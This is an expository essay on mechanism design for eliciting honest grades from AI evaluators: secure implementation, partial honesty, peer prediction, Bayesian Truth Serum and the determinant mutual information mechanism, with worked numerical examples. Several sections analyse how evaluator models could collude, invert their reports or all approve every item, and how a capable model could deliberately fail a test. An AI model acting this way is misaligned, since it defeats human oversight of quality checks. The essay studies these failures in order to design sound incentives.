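Suppose each evaluator has single-peaked preferences, meaning that it has a favourite grade and likes other grades less the further they lie from it on either side. Saijo and colleagues prove that without payments, every securely implementable social choice function is dictatorial, meaning that the same evaluator always gets its favourite among the grades the function can produce. A function that always gives the same grade counts as a trivial case, because there is only one grade to choose.

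The proof starts with the case where every evaluator tells the same lie. If a rule that can produce grades from 0 to 10 is strategy-proof, it must give a 10 when everyone reports 10 as their favourite and a 0 when everyone reports 0. Suppose everyone's favourite is 10 but everyone reports 0. If no evaluator could change the grade by switching to 10 alone, these reports would be an equilibrium with the worst possible grade. So under a secure rule, at least one evaluator must be able to change the grade alone when all the others report 0. Saijo and colleagues use similar steps to show that one such evaluator can move the grade to either end of the range, and finally to any grade in it.

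This is a severe limit for a panel, which exists to combine several judgments. A rule that accepts more than one grade as right for the same preferences avoids dictatorship but is inefficient. For example, a veto rule could keep a default grade of 2 unless everyone accepts a change. Evaluators with favourites of 4, 6 and 8 would all prefer a 4 to a 2, but the rule still counts the 2 as acceptable.

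Other problems without payments give similar results. Velez and Brown report that when agents with single-peaked preferences divide a fixed supply, the only secure rule that treats them symmetrically is an equal split, whatever they ask for. Nishizaki (2018), in *Strategy-Proof Mechanism Design with Boundedly Rational Agents*, lists studies of voting, exchange, queueing, housing and school choice, and concludes that they rarely found a nontrivial secure rule.

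### Evaluators who want only reward

The evaluators discussed so far care about the verdict. A model trained only to maximize its reward may not, which creates a more basic problem.

Suppose several evaluators all know whether an item is good or bad, and each cares only about its own reward. The designer can't observe the quality but wants to approve good items and reject bad ones. Let Rᵢ(m) be evaluator i's reward when the reports are m. These reports are a Nash equilibrium if, for every evaluator i and every other report mᵢ′ it could make,

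Rᵢ(mᵢ, m₋ᵢ) ≥ Rᵢ(mᵢ′, m₋ᵢ).

Exactly the same reports are equilibria whether the item is good or bad, because the designer does not observe quality and so cannot base rewards on it, and the evaluators' preferences do not depend on it either. Full implementation would require every one of these equilibria to lead to approval if the item is good and to rejection if it is bad, which is impossible. A designer can fully implement only constant targets, such as approving everything.

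Larger rewards, bonuses for finding faults and extra evaluators don't change this conclusion, because they only change the function Rᵢ. For example, if two evaluators are rewarded for agreeing, it is an equilibrium for both to pass a proof and also for both to fail it, whether or not the proof is valid. One of these equilibria is honest in each case, so partial implementation is possible, but the rewards don't favor the honest one.

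Making honesty a dominant strategy doesn't solve the problem. If honesty is dominant when the item is good, "pass" must earn at least as much as "fail" whatever the other evaluators report. If honesty is also dominant when the item is bad, "fail" must earn at least as much as "pass" whatever they report. The two verdicts must then always earn the same, so an evaluator has no reason to prefer one to the other.

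The argument covers any evaluators whose ranking of outcomes is the same whatever the item's quality, including one that always wants approval. It is a special case of Maskin monotonicity, a condition that every Nash-implementable target must satisfy. Under this condition, an outcome that is right in one state must also be right in a second state if no agent ranks it lower against any alternative there. So if the evaluators' rankings don't change with the item's quality, the right outcome can't either. The argument doesn't cover an evaluator that wants accurate verdicts, because it prefers approval for good items and rejection for bad ones.

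Reward-only evaluators avoid this problem if their signals are private and correlated. When everyone knows an item's quality, good and bad items create two separate games with identical rewards. When signals are private, all the possible signals belong to one game, and an evaluator compares reports using its beliefs about what its peer saw. Its signal therefore changes the expected reward of each report, even though the reward rule does not use that signal.

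A designer can use this difference to remove some bad equilibria. Suppose both evaluators see a pass on 70% of items and both see a fail on 10%. On another 10% only the first sees a pass, and on the last 10% only the second does. The designer pays 1 for agreeing on a pass and 2 for agreeing on a fail. If both evaluators knew each item's quality, always reporting the opposite would be an equilibrium. With private signals it isn't, because when one evaluator sees a fail, there is a 50% chance that its peer saw a pass. If the peer inverts its reports, saying "pass" then earns 0.5 on average and saying "fail" earns 1, so the evaluator does better by reporting the fail honestly. Honesty is still an equilibrium. If the peer is honest, an evaluator that sees a pass earns 0.875 on average by saying "pass" and 0.25 by saying "fail". An evaluator that sees a fail earns 1 by saying "fail" and 0.5 by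 saying "pass".

Private signals do not remove every bad equilibrium, though. If its peer always reports "fail", an evaluator here does best by always reporting "fail" too. More generally, any mechanism that allows finitely many reports and bases rewards only on those reports has at least one uninformative equilibrium. If an evaluator's peers ignore their signals, its own signal does not help it predict its reward, so it gains nothing by using it. When all the evaluators ignore their signals, they face a finite game, which always has a Nash equilibrium, possibly one in which they randomize.

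### Secure and non-secure mechanisms in the laboratory

Experiments can test whether bad equilibria matter in practice. Saijo and colleagues report that very few subjects revealed their true values in earlier experiments with the pivotal mechanism and the second-price auction. Neither mechanism is secure, so Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato joined Timothy Cason to test whether a secure mechanism does better.

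Their *Secure Implementation Experiments* compared two strategy-proof, two-player mechanisms. The first, the pivotal mechanism for a yes-or-no project, has many Nash equilibria. In the second, a Groves mechanism for players with single-peaked preferences, honesty is the only Nash equilibrium. The instructions contained detailed payoff tables, and each subject knew only their own preferences.

*The pivotal mechanism revisited* reports that the secure mechanism reached the dominant strategy equilibrium outcome 81% of the time, compared with only 50% for the pivotal mechanism.

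Many subjects who missed their dominant strategy in the pivotal mechanism still ended up in a Nash equilibrium. Hagiwara (2019), in *Double Implementation in Dominant Strategy Equilibria and Ex Post Equilibria*, suggests that this is because once one player finds the dominant strategy, the other only has to find a best reply to it, which should be easier. When a player's peer is honest, the player's payoff under the pivotal mechanism is highest when the decision maximizes the true total value, so any best reply leads to the right decision, apart from ties. The frequent Nash play therefore doesn't show that the pairs often made wrong decisions.

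The comparison also can't isolate the effect of bad equilibria, because under the secure mechanism every lie lowers the liar's payoff, while under the pivotal mechanism many lies have no effect on it. Saijo and colleagues suggest that subjects in the earlier experiments may have been under too little pressure to play their dominant strategies. Subjects may have been honest more often under the secure mechanism because lying lowered their payoffs, because there were no bad equilibria, or both. Even under the secure mechanism, about one outcome in five was not the dominant strategy equilibrium.

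Another experiment, published by James Andreoni and colleagues in 2007, kept the mechanism fixed and varied what players knew. Bidders in second-price auctions knew either only their own value or everyone's. Velez and Brown reanalysed the data, which cover 1,200 bids and 300 auctions in each condition.

| | Bidders know only their own value | Bidders know all values |
|---|---|---|
| Bids equal to the bidder's value | 68% | 51% |
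| Auctions where the price equals the second-highest value | 67% | 37% |
| Average gap between that price and value, last ten rounds | 1.0% | 15.1% |
| Winner's value as a share of the highest value | 98% | 95% |

By the end, prices were almost exactly right when bidders' values were private, but they stayed too high when bidders knew one another's values. In that case, losing bidders kept overbidding, which the experimenters attributed to spite. The object still usually went to a bidder who valued it highly. Copies of the same model may be closer to bidders who know one another's values, since each copy can infer a lot about the others' preferences from its own.

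### Partial honesty

Researchers have proposed several standards weaker than secure implementation, each of which relies on some assumption about how agents behave.

An agent is partially honest if it tells the truth whenever lying would not get it a better outcome. Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen found in 2012 that, with at least three agents, a single partially honest one greatly enlarges the set of targets that a designer can implement in Nash equilibrium. The designer doesn't need to know which agent it is. According to Nishizaki, Alejandro Saporiti showed in 2014 that with partially honest agents, strategy-proofness is necessary and sufficient for secure implementation, so the rectangular property is no longer needed.

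Strategy-proofness is enough when every agent is partially honest. In any Nash equilibrium of the direct mechanism, an agent that lies does exactly as well as it would by telling the truth. A partially honest agent would tell the truth in that case, so the only equilibrium is the honest one.

In the pivotal example, one partially honest evaluator is enough. If its peer reports −10, the partially honest evaluator can't profitably change the decision, so it reports its true value of +1. The peer now gets −1 by reporting −10 and +1 by being honest, so it switches too. The median rule needs more than one partially honest evaluator. Suppose the evaluators' favourites are again 4, 6 and 8, and only the first is partially honest. If all three report 4, the first is being honest and neither of the others can move the median alone, so the grade stays at 4. If the second is also partially honest, it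 reports 6 instead. The third then gains by reporting 8, which raises the median to the right grade of 6.

The impossibility for reward-only evaluators also no longer holds if they are partially honest, because they then slightly prefer the honest report, which depends on the item's quality. If all of them are partially honest, a flat reward is enough to make them all report truthfully. Agreement pay can do worse than a flat reward. If an evaluator's peer always reports "pass", the evaluator gives up a reward of 1 by honestly reporting a fail, which a partially honest evaluator will not do.

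Partial honesty assumes that an AI evaluator will tell the truth when lying would earn it exactly the same reward. Training a model to be truthful might produce this tendency, but a slight pull towards high grades, or towards agreeing with other models, would outweigh it. The language models tested by Zhou and colleagues stated much higher confidence when only selection was rewarded, which shows how readily honesty can give way to an incentive. A designer who relies on partial honesty should therefore check how a model behaves when lying and honesty earn the same reward, since its behaviour when honesty earns more is weak evidence of this.

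### A limited number of deviators

Nishizaki assumes instead that most agents play their dominant strategies. Under *k*-secure implementation, the outcome must be right in every equilibrium where at most *k* of the *n* agents choose a best reply other than their dominant strategy. This is ordinary implementation in dominant strategies when *k* is 0 and secure implementation when *k* equals *n*.

Majority voting between two outcomes meets the standard if the number of agents who prefer the majority's outcome exceeds half of all agents by more than *k*. Suppose nine evaluators vote on an item and seven want it to pass. Seven exceeds half of nine by 2.5, so *k* can be at most 2 and the guarantee covers two deviators. Even if two supporters vote "fail", the item passes by five votes to four.

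In this example, three deviators couldn't sustain the wrong verdict either. If three supporters vote "fail", the item loses by five votes to four, and any of them could reverse the result by switching back. But with four deviators, the item loses by six votes to three and no single supporter can change the verdict, so this is a bad equilibrium. The guarantee is weaker when opinion is more evenly divided. If only five of the nine want the item to pass, two deviators are enough for a bad equilibrium.

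This standard is harder to apply to AI evaluators for two reasons. First, a broken or compromised evaluator may not choose a best reply at all. Nishizaki contrasts *k*-secure implementation with an earlier standard by Kfir Eliaz, which allows for a limited number of faulty agents that might do anything. Second, evaluators built on the same model are likely to deviate together. Among nine copies of one model, none may deviate on one item and all nine on the next, and a limit on *k* is then of little use. A panel of models from different developers fits the assumption better, if their training hasn't given them the same habits.

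### Equilibria that hold for every preference

In an ex post equilibrium, each agent's strategy specifies a report for every preference the agent might have, and the resulting reports are a Nash equilibrium for every combination of preferences. Hagiwara studies rules that implement a target in both dominant strategies and ex post equilibria. This is less demanding than secure implementation, because a bad Nash equilibrium counts against a rule only if it is part of an ex post equilibrium.

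The pivotal example, which failed before, can now pass. "Report −10 whatever approval is worth" is not an ex post equilibrium strategy if approval might be worth 20 to an evaluator, because that evaluator would gain by paying 10 to swing the decision. If approval could never be worth more than 10 to either evaluator, it remains an ex post equilibrium strategy. The median rule still fails, because "always report 9" is a best reply to itself whatever the evaluators prefer.

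This standard suits a trained evaluator whose policy stays fixed across many different items, but it is less suitable for one that can reason about each item separately and coordinate with others on a different lie each time.

### When costlier mistakes are rarer

If agents choose reports with lower expected payoffs less often, as Velez and Brown assume, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness are enough. Majority voting on pass/fail verdicts then qualifies again when the number of evaluators is odd and all of them have strict preferences, because it is the median rule with two grades.

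It also removes the equilibrium in which both evaluators report −10 under the pivotal mechanism. Suppose the peer reports its true +1 with probability p and −10 otherwise. An evaluator then gets p on average by being honest and −p by reporting −10, so honesty is better by 2p. However, the pivotal mechanism is bossy, because an evaluator can sometimes raise its peer's charge without affecting its own payoff. The result for non-bossy rules therefore doesn't guarantee that the payments are right.

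Under bossy rules, whether a bad equilibrium survives can depend on what agents consider possible. Velez and Brown describe a second-price auction with three bidders, two of whom value the object at 5 while the third values it at either 10 or 6. The two low bidders are sure to lose, so each can bid 4 half the time without being worse off. When both bid 4, the price falls from 5 to 4. If they also thought that the third bidder's value might be 1, they could miss out on the object by bidding low, and the bad equilibrium would disappear. A designer could apply this by varying the panel or the items so that no evaluator can be sure that its report is irrelevant.

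The incentive to be honest may still be weak. If the cases that expose a lie are unlikely, the expected loss from lying is small, and Velez and Brown note that the guarantee may then apply only to behaviour very close to equilibrium. Language models raise the same problem when honest reports are rare. A model that samples its answers usually gives every report some probability, so it is rarely certain to lie. But if two evaluators trained to report −10 each give the honest answer once in a thousand times, honesty earns only 0.002 points more on average. Training would have to detect that difference amid much larger random variation in reward.

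## Scoring each evaluator against its peers' reports

Rewarding agreement gives an evaluator a reason to hide a surprising observation. If most items pass, an evaluator that sees a fail may still think its peer probably saw a pass, in which case reporting "pass" has the higher expected reward. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, removed this incentive with a method they named peer prediction. They wanted honest product reviews and referee reports when nobody would ever check the true quality of what was reviewed. In their method, the designer treats each report as a forecast of a peer's report and rewards the forecast using a proper scoring rule.

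### A grade as a forecast

In their example, an item is equally likely to be good or bad. Each evaluator sees a pass on 85% of good items and 45% of bad ones, and the two make their errors independently. By Bayes' rule, if one evaluator sees a pass, there is a 71% chance that its peer did too. If it sees a fail, the chance that its peer saw a pass is still 54%.

The designer therefore treats "pass" as a forecast that the peer will say "pass" with probability 0.71, and "fail" as a forecast that the peer will say "pass" with probability 0.54. The quadratic score 1 − (r − y)², where r is the forecast and y is 1 if the peer says "pass" and 0 if not, gives the following rewards.

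| | Peer says pass | Peer says fail |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator says pass | 0.917 | 0.494 |
| Evaluator says fail | 0.784 | 0.713 |

A report of "fail" earns more when the peer reports "pass", because the peer is more likely to report "pass" even when the evaluator has seen a fail, and the forecast used to score "fail" reflects this. If the peer is honest, an evaluator that sees a fail has an expected score of 0.751 for reporting "fail" and 0.720 for reporting "pass". An evaluator that sees a pass has an expected score of 0.795 for reporting "pass" and 0.764 for reporting "fail".

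The method works whenever different signals lead to different beliefs about the peer's report, a condition that Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. They show that this condition fails only for a set of probability distributions with measure zero. When it holds, honesty is each evaluator's strict best reply to an honest peer. The evaluators don't have to do any Bayesian arithmetic, as long as they trust the designer to do it correctly.

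Lying lowers an evaluator's expected reward by only 0.031 points here, though. An evaluator that always says "pass" without reading the item expects 0.769 against an honest peer, only 0.011 less than the 0.780 it would average by reading the item and reporting honestly. The designer can widen both gaps by multiplying every reward by the same number, which leaves honesty the best reply. If reading the item takes effort equivalent to 1 point, a factor of 93 is enough to make reading worthwhile. If an outside party instead gives the evaluator 1 point for saying "pass", a factor of 33 is enough to make honesty worthwhile.

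A larger factor doesn't help if the peer is dishonest. If the peer always says "pass", the evaluator earns 0.917 by doing the same and 0.784 by saying "fail". "Always pass" is therefore an equilibrium, and both evaluators earn more from it than from honesty.

Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, report that "always pass" and "always fail" are both equilibria in every scheme of this kind that uses two grades and compares each report with only one other. Let D₁ be what an evaluator gains by reporting "pass" instead of "fail" when its peer reports "pass", and D₀ the same gain when its peer reports "fail". For honesty to be a strict best reply, the average of D₁ and D₀, weighted by the evaluator's beliefs about its peer's report, must be positive after it sees a pass and negative after it sees a fail. Seeing a pass only shifts weight towards D₁, so D₁ must be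 positive and D₀ negative. If a peer always gives the same grade, the evaluator's best reply is therefore to match it.

If both evaluators face the same rewards, they must also be able to earn more than honesty would by always giving the same one of the two grades. Whenever their honest grades differ, each earns less than it would have by matching its peer. The average reward for honesty is therefore lower than a weighted average of the two matching rewards, and so lower than the larger one. Jurca and Faltings avoid this by comparing each report with at least four others and giving the highest reward for matching all but one, so that unanimous panels no longer earn the most.

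Miller and colleagues suggest another partial remedy for panels of three or more. The designer subtracts another evaluator's score from each evaluator's reward, choosing a score that the evaluator being rewarded can't influence. Rewards then always sum to zero, so the panel as a whole can't gain by colluding. But the subtraction doesn't change anyone's best reply, so "always pass" is still an equilibrium.

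Some evidence suggests that people don't settle on honesty under these payments. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. However, the task took almost no effort, and nobody told the participants that honesty was an equilibrium.

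### Asking for the forecast itself

Peer prediction requires the designer to know the evaluators' shared prior beliefs in order to convert "fail" into a forecast of 0.54. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, instead asks each respondent to give an answer and predict how the others will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the respondents predicted, and a prediction scores higher the closer it is to the actual distribution of answers. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a page from Prelec's lab, lists medical diagnosis, chess and political forecasting among its applications.

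The respondents still need a common prior, but the designer no longer has to know it. However, honesty is guaranteed to be an equilibrium only with infinitely many respondents, so the guarantee does not cover a panel of three graders.

A designer that doesn't know the prior also loses a way to distinguish honest reports from ones in which every evaluator relabels the signals in the same way, such as saying "pass" for a fail and "fail" for a pass. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of mechanisms that don't rely on knowing the prior, honesty can never earn a strictly higher reward than these relabeling equilibria.

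### AI agents with their own preferences

Bergemann and colleagues apply peer scoring to AI agents that care about the decision as well as the reward. An agent's type describes what it can do, what it wants, what it knows, and what it believes about the other agents. Each agent reports a type, the mechanism recommends an action, and the agent then acts. The agent receives its private utility from the actions plus a reward. The designer has to make it worthwhile for agents to report honestly and to follow the recommendations, and must also deter them from lying and then disobeying.

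In the general framework, agents can understate their abilities but not overstate them, since a capable model can fail a test on purpose but a weak one can't pass by pretending. Bergemann and colleagues prove that any equilibrium outcome of some mechanism is also an equilibrium outcome of one in which agents report their types honestly and follow recommendations. For peer scoring, they instead let every agent claim to be any type. They assume at least two agents and finitely many types.

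Let β[t](s) be the probability that an agent of type t assigns to its peers having types s. Under the separation condition, β[t] and β[r] differ whenever t and r are different types of the same agent, so an agent's beliefs about its peers identify its type.

If an agent reports type r, its peers report s, and the agents take the recommended actions a in state θ, its reward is

Λ × (2β[r](s) − Σ β[r](s′)²) − u[r](a, θ).

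The sum runs over all the peer types s′ that the agent considers possible. The bracketed part is a quadratic score for the forecast that goes with the reported type, and the scale factor Λ multiplies this score. The last term subtracts the private utility of the reported type. Taking any other action, or reporting a type that isn't on the designer's list, earns a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to prohibiting it.

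Their Proposition 7 states that, if the separation condition holds and Λ is large enough, this reward implements any rule whose recommended actions the agents can carry out. The proof compares what an agent loses by lying with the most it could gain.

Suppose an agent's true type is t and its peers are honest. If it reports r, its expected score is

Σ β[t](s)² − Σ (β[t](s) − β[r](s))².

The first sum doesn't depend on the report, so lying lowers the score by the squared distance between the two beliefs. Let δ be the smallest squared distance between the beliefs of any two types of the same agent. It is positive because there are finitely many types and no two of them share a belief. An agent that lies therefore loses at least Λδ.

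An honest agent's private utility cancels exactly, since the designer subtracts what the agent receives. For an agent that lies, the difference u[t](a, θ) − u[r](a, θ) remains. Let M be the largest absolute value of this difference. The net gain from lying is at most M − Λδ, which is zero or less whenever Λ is at least M/δ.

### A two-type example and its bad equilibrium

Bergemann and colleagues illustrate the result with two agents and a state that is good or bad with equal probability. In the good state, both agents have type H. In the bad state, one agent picked at random has type L and the other has type H. Each agent gets 1 point of private utility from choosing the high action, such as approving an item. The human gets 1 point if both agents approve in the good state or both reject in the bad one, and 0 otherwise. The right rule is to approve only if both agents report H.

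An agent of type H believes there is a 2/3 chance that its peer is also H. An agent of type L is certain that its peer is H, because the two are never both L. These beliefs produce the following scores, before multiplication by Λ.

| | Peer reports H | Peer reports L |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reports H | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports L | 1 | −1 |

If the peer is honest, an agent of type H expects (2/3) × (7/9) + (1/3) × (1/9) = 5/9 from honesty and 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 from reporting L. An agent of type L expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from reporting H. For both types, honesty is better by 2/9, the squared distance between their beliefs. Both types get the same private utility from approval, so M is zero and any positive Λ works. If their utilities could differ by up to 3 points, Λ would need to be at least 3/(2/9) = 13.5.

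But suppose agent 1 always reports H and agent 2 always reports L, whatever their types. Agent 1 scores 1/9, and would score −1 if it switched to L. Agent 2 scores 1, and would score 7/9 if it switched to H. Neither gains by changing its report, so this is also an equilibrium. The mechanism now rejects every item, so the human's expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/2, which is no better than ignoring the agents and rejecting everything.

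Agent 2 even prefers this equilibrium to the honest one, in which each agent averages 2/3. Raising Λ doesn't help, because it multiplies agent 1's loss from leaving either equilibrium. Before scaling, agent 1 loses 10/9 by leaving the bad equilibrium and only 2/9 by leaving the honest one.

The agents can also reach an uninformative equilibrium without taking different roles. If both ignore their types and report H with probability 5/6, each is indifferent between the two reports and averages 2/3, the same as in the honest equilibrium. The human's expected payoff is again 1/2. Two copies of a model that chose their reports jointly could get 7/9 each by always reporting H, and every item would be approved. This isn't an equilibrium, because either copy would gain by secretly switching to L, but copies that can rely on each other not to switch could still do it.

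Proposition 7 therefore gives only partial implementation. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge this and leave robust full implementation, which they call important, to future work. Another of their schemes couples the rewards of two agents and has a unique equilibrium, but under different assumptions.

### What the designer must know

Even the honest equilibrium depends on the designer knowing what each type believes. Suppose an agent of type H in the example believes its peer has a 90% chance of being H, while the designer assumes 2/3. The agent expects 0.71 from reporting H and 0.80 from reporting L, so it lies. Lying becomes the better choice once the agent's belief exceeds 5/6, which is halfway between the beliefs that the designer has listed for the two types. This is because the expected quadratic score is higher for whichever listed belief is closer to the agent's own. Changing Λ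 doesn't move this threshold.

Miller and colleagues suggest estimating beliefs from past ratings. This seems practical for AI evaluators, which can grade thousands of items cheaply, but dishonest grades would distort the estimates. Qiu and colleagues use their separate model to make the estimates.

An evaluator may also know something about its peer that the designer doesn't. In the pass/fail example, suppose it finds a subtle flaw that its peer usually misses. It sees a fail but gives the peer a 90% chance of saying "pass". Reporting "pass" produces a forecast of 0.71, which is closer to that belief than the 0.54 produced by reporting "fail", so the evaluator expects a better score for saying "pass". The scheme therefore discourages evaluators from reporting faults that others overlook, which is a serious problem for quality control. Miller and colleagues recommend asking for separate reports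 on every aspect that helps predict the peer's grade. That is feasible for the food and decor of a restaurant, but harder for flaws that nobody has listed in advance.

Economists have studied similar assumptions in the problem of surplus extraction, where a seller uses the correlation between buyers' information to charge each buyer the full amount the purchase is worth to them. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s that this is usually possible. Their result requires that no type's belief be an average of other types' beliefs, which is a stronger condition than distinct beliefs. Bergemann and colleagues need only distinct beliefs because their designer doesn't mind how much reward the agents end up with.

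Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study the case where the designer knows only a range of possible beliefs for each type. Full extraction is still possible only if the ranges are narrow enough. When they overlap enough, the designer can do no better than offer everyone the same contract. In a grading scheme, an evaluator's reward would then not depend on its own report, so it would have no reason to be honest.

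A reward of this form may also need something close to an answer key, because the formula subtracts a private utility that can depend on the state θ. When it does, the designer must know θ to calculate the utility. This isn't a problem in the two-type example, where each agent's utility depends only on its own action, but it would be for an agent that wanted only the bad items released.

### When types share beliefs or form a continuum

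The separation condition is more plausible for observations than for preferences. Two evaluators that saw different things will usually have different beliefs about what a peer saw. But suppose two types both saw a pass, and one also gains 3 points if the item is released. This hidden interest needn't change its beliefs about its peer. If the biased type reports honestly, the designer subtracts the 3 points. If it claims to be the unbiased type, it gets the same expected score and keeps the 3 points, so it lies however large Λ is.

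Lopomo and colleagues credit Zvika Neeman with the point that surplus extraction fails if types with the same beliefs can have different amounts at stake. They also describe a dispute over how common such cases are, which depends on the mathematical definition of "typical". Copies of one model might escape the problem, because a biased copy has reason to expect that other copies are biased too. A model with an unusual preference would still face the problem if it did not expect its peers to share that preference.

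Beliefs that differ slightly satisfy the condition but require very large rewards. If two types differ by 0.01 in the probability they assign to a peer reporting a pass, the squared distance is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. If M is 3, Λ would have to be 15,000.

With a continuum of types, δ can shrink to zero, and then no finite Λ is enough for this proof. Suppose an agent's private value for release can be any number x between 0 and 1, and the squared distance between the beliefs of types x and x′ is (x − x′)². If the item will be released anyway, understating x by d saves the agent d points and loses it Λd² points. Its best lie is d = 1/(2Λ), which is 0.05 when Λ is 10, 0.005 when Λ is 100, and above zero for any finite Λ.

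Surplus extraction has a similar gap between approximate and exact results. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) reports that Preston McAfee and Philip Reny found conditions under which a designer can leave agents with arbitrarily little surplus. It also gives a counterexample with infinitely many types in which the designer can't extract all of it, even with an infinite menu of contracts. In a grading scheme, a small misstatement may be tolerable if the grade is a number, but it is more of a problem if the decision changes abruptly at a threshold.

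### How large the rewards can get

M is finite in the proof because there are finitely many types, actions and states, but the designer needs a numerical upper bound on M to choose Λ. A model with a larger stake in the outcome than the designer allowed for may still gain by lying, and M is not finite for an agent that would accept any penalty to get its way.

Bergemann and colleagues argue that rewards for AI agents can be as large as the designer likes, since raising them need not cost money. Human participants have budgets and limited liability, which Lopomo and colleagues list among the reasons that surplus extraction can fail. But AI training has limits too, because many reinforcement learning methods rescale or clip rewards before updating the model. Multiplying a score by 15,000 may therefore have little additional effect. And if the designer only promises points to a model that has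 already been trained, the size of the reward matters only as far as points influence the model's behavior.

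## Making honesty dominant by scoring many items at once

A designer who sees two evaluators pass a single item can't tell whether they read it or pass everything. The designer can tell the difference over a batch of items by also looking at how often each evaluator says "pass" overall. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) introduced the first mechanism based on this idea, mainly for crowd workers and for students who mark one another's coursework.

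All items in a batch come from the same source, so an evaluator has no reason to expect more of one than of another before reading them. For each item, the evaluator earns 1 if its grade matches its peer's and 0 otherwise, minus an estimate of how often the two would match by chance. In the simplest version, the designer picks a second item that the evaluator graded and a third that the peer graded, and subtracts 1 if those two grades match.

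In the pass/fail example, two honest evaluators agree on 80% of items, and their grades for unrelated items match half the time. Each therefore expects 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per item. If both always say "pass", each gets 1 − 1 = 0, whereas under agreement pay this strategy earned more than honesty.

Guessing earns nothing either, so the mechanism also rewards effort. If each evaluator grades correctly with probability p and a share g of the items is good, honest work earns an amount proportional to (2p − 1)²g(1 − g). If p is 0.9, this is 0.16 when half the items are good but only 0.03 when 95% are. If nearly all the items were good, the designer would have to scale up the rewards a lot.

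Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that working hard and reporting honestly is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives evaluators a higher reward. They assume pass/fail grades and evaluators that are at least as accurate as a coin toss. If there is any chance, however small, that a trusted evaluator also grades each item, the honest equilibrium is essentially the only one.

Honesty is still not dominant. If a peer inverts its signals, an honest evaluator agrees with it on 20% of items and has an expected score of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. Inverting its own signals too would raise the evaluator's expected score to 0.3.

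### Paying for dependence

*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) gives a more general principle. Any strategy turns an evaluator's signal into a report, perhaps with some randomness, without adding information about what the peer saw. This step, called garbling, can't make the report more informative about the peer than the signal was. The designer should therefore reward evaluators according to a measure of dependence between their reports that is zero when the reports are independent and that no garbling can raise.

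Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy. Whatever strategy the peer uses, the evaluator's report is a garbled version of its own signal, so the report can be no more dependent on the peer's report than the signal is. Honest reporting reaches that limit. Under the same rule, an honest evaluator that starts garbling its signal can never raise anyone else's expected reward.

Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure in information theory, has these properties. In the running example, it is 0.28 bits when both evaluators are honest, 0.10 bits when one flips each of its reports with probability 0.2, and 0 when one always reports "pass".

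Computing Shannon mutual information requires the joint distribution of the reports, but the designer sees only a sample of them. A payment that equals the mutual information on average would be enough, since evaluators are assumed to maximize expected reward. However, no such payment exists when the number of items is fixed. The probability of any particular set of reports is then a product of joint probabilities, so the expected payment is a polynomial in those probabilities, while Shannon mutual information contains logarithms. Kong and Schoenebeck's mechanisms for many items therefore need a very large number of items.

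### The determinant mechanism

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure without logarithms called determinant mutual information (DMI). DMI is the absolute value of the determinant of the two evaluators' joint distribution. For pass/fail grades, the determinant is the product of the two agreement probabilities minus the product of the two disagreement probabilities. In the running example, DMI is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. It is zero when the reports are independent.

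The mechanism has four steps.

1. Both evaluators grade the same items without communicating. There must be at least twice as many items as grades, so at least four for pass/fail.
2. The designer splits the items into two groups, each with at least as many items as there are grades.
3. For each group, the designer fills in a count matrix. Its rows are one evaluator's grades, its columns are the peer's, and each cell counts the items with that pair of grades.
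4. The designer multiplies the determinants of the two matrices, and the product is the reward. An evaluator with several peers gets the sum of these products.

With four pass/fail items, each group has two. A group's determinant is 1 if both evaluators pass one item and both fail the other, −1 if they disagree on both items in opposite directions, and 0 otherwise. For two honest evaluators, the determinant is 1 with probability 2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 and −1 with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.02, so its expected value is 0.30. The two groups are independent, so the expected reward is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

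Suppose one evaluator flips each report with probability 0.2. Both agreement probabilities fall to 0.34 and both disagreement probabilities rise to 0.16. The expected determinant drops to 2 × (0.34² − 0.16²) = 0.18, and the expected reward drops to 0.0324. If the evaluator always says "pass", one row of each count matrix is all zeros, so the reward is always 0.

The proof needs the split into two groups. A single determinant would be negative on average against a peer that inverts its reports, so honest reporting would lose again. Squaring the determinant of one group would fix the sign but reward noise, since two evaluators tossing fair coins would average 0.25. Multiplying two independent determinants gives an expected score equal to the square of the average determinant, which is never negative and is exactly zero for coin tosses.

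### Why honesty is dominant

Let x be the probability that an evaluator says "pass" after seeing a pass, and y the probability that it says "pass" after seeing a fail. Its strategy is then a matrix with rows (x, 1 − x) and (y, 1 − y), whose determinant is x − y. The joint distribution of the reports is the joint distribution of the signals multiplied by each evaluator's strategy matrix. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so with four items the expected reward is

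0.09 × (x − y)² × (x′ − y′)²,

where x′ and y′ describe the peer. The evaluator controls only the factor (x − y)², which is at most 1, and honesty always attains that maximum.

| Strategy | x | y | Expected reward, honest peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Flip each report with probability 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.0324 |
| Turn half of all fails into passes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Always pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
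| Invert | 0 | 1 | 0.09 |

The same argument works for any number of grades. A matrix whose rows are probability distributions has a determinant between −1 and 1, and the determinant equals −1 or 1 only if the matrix relabels the grades one for one.

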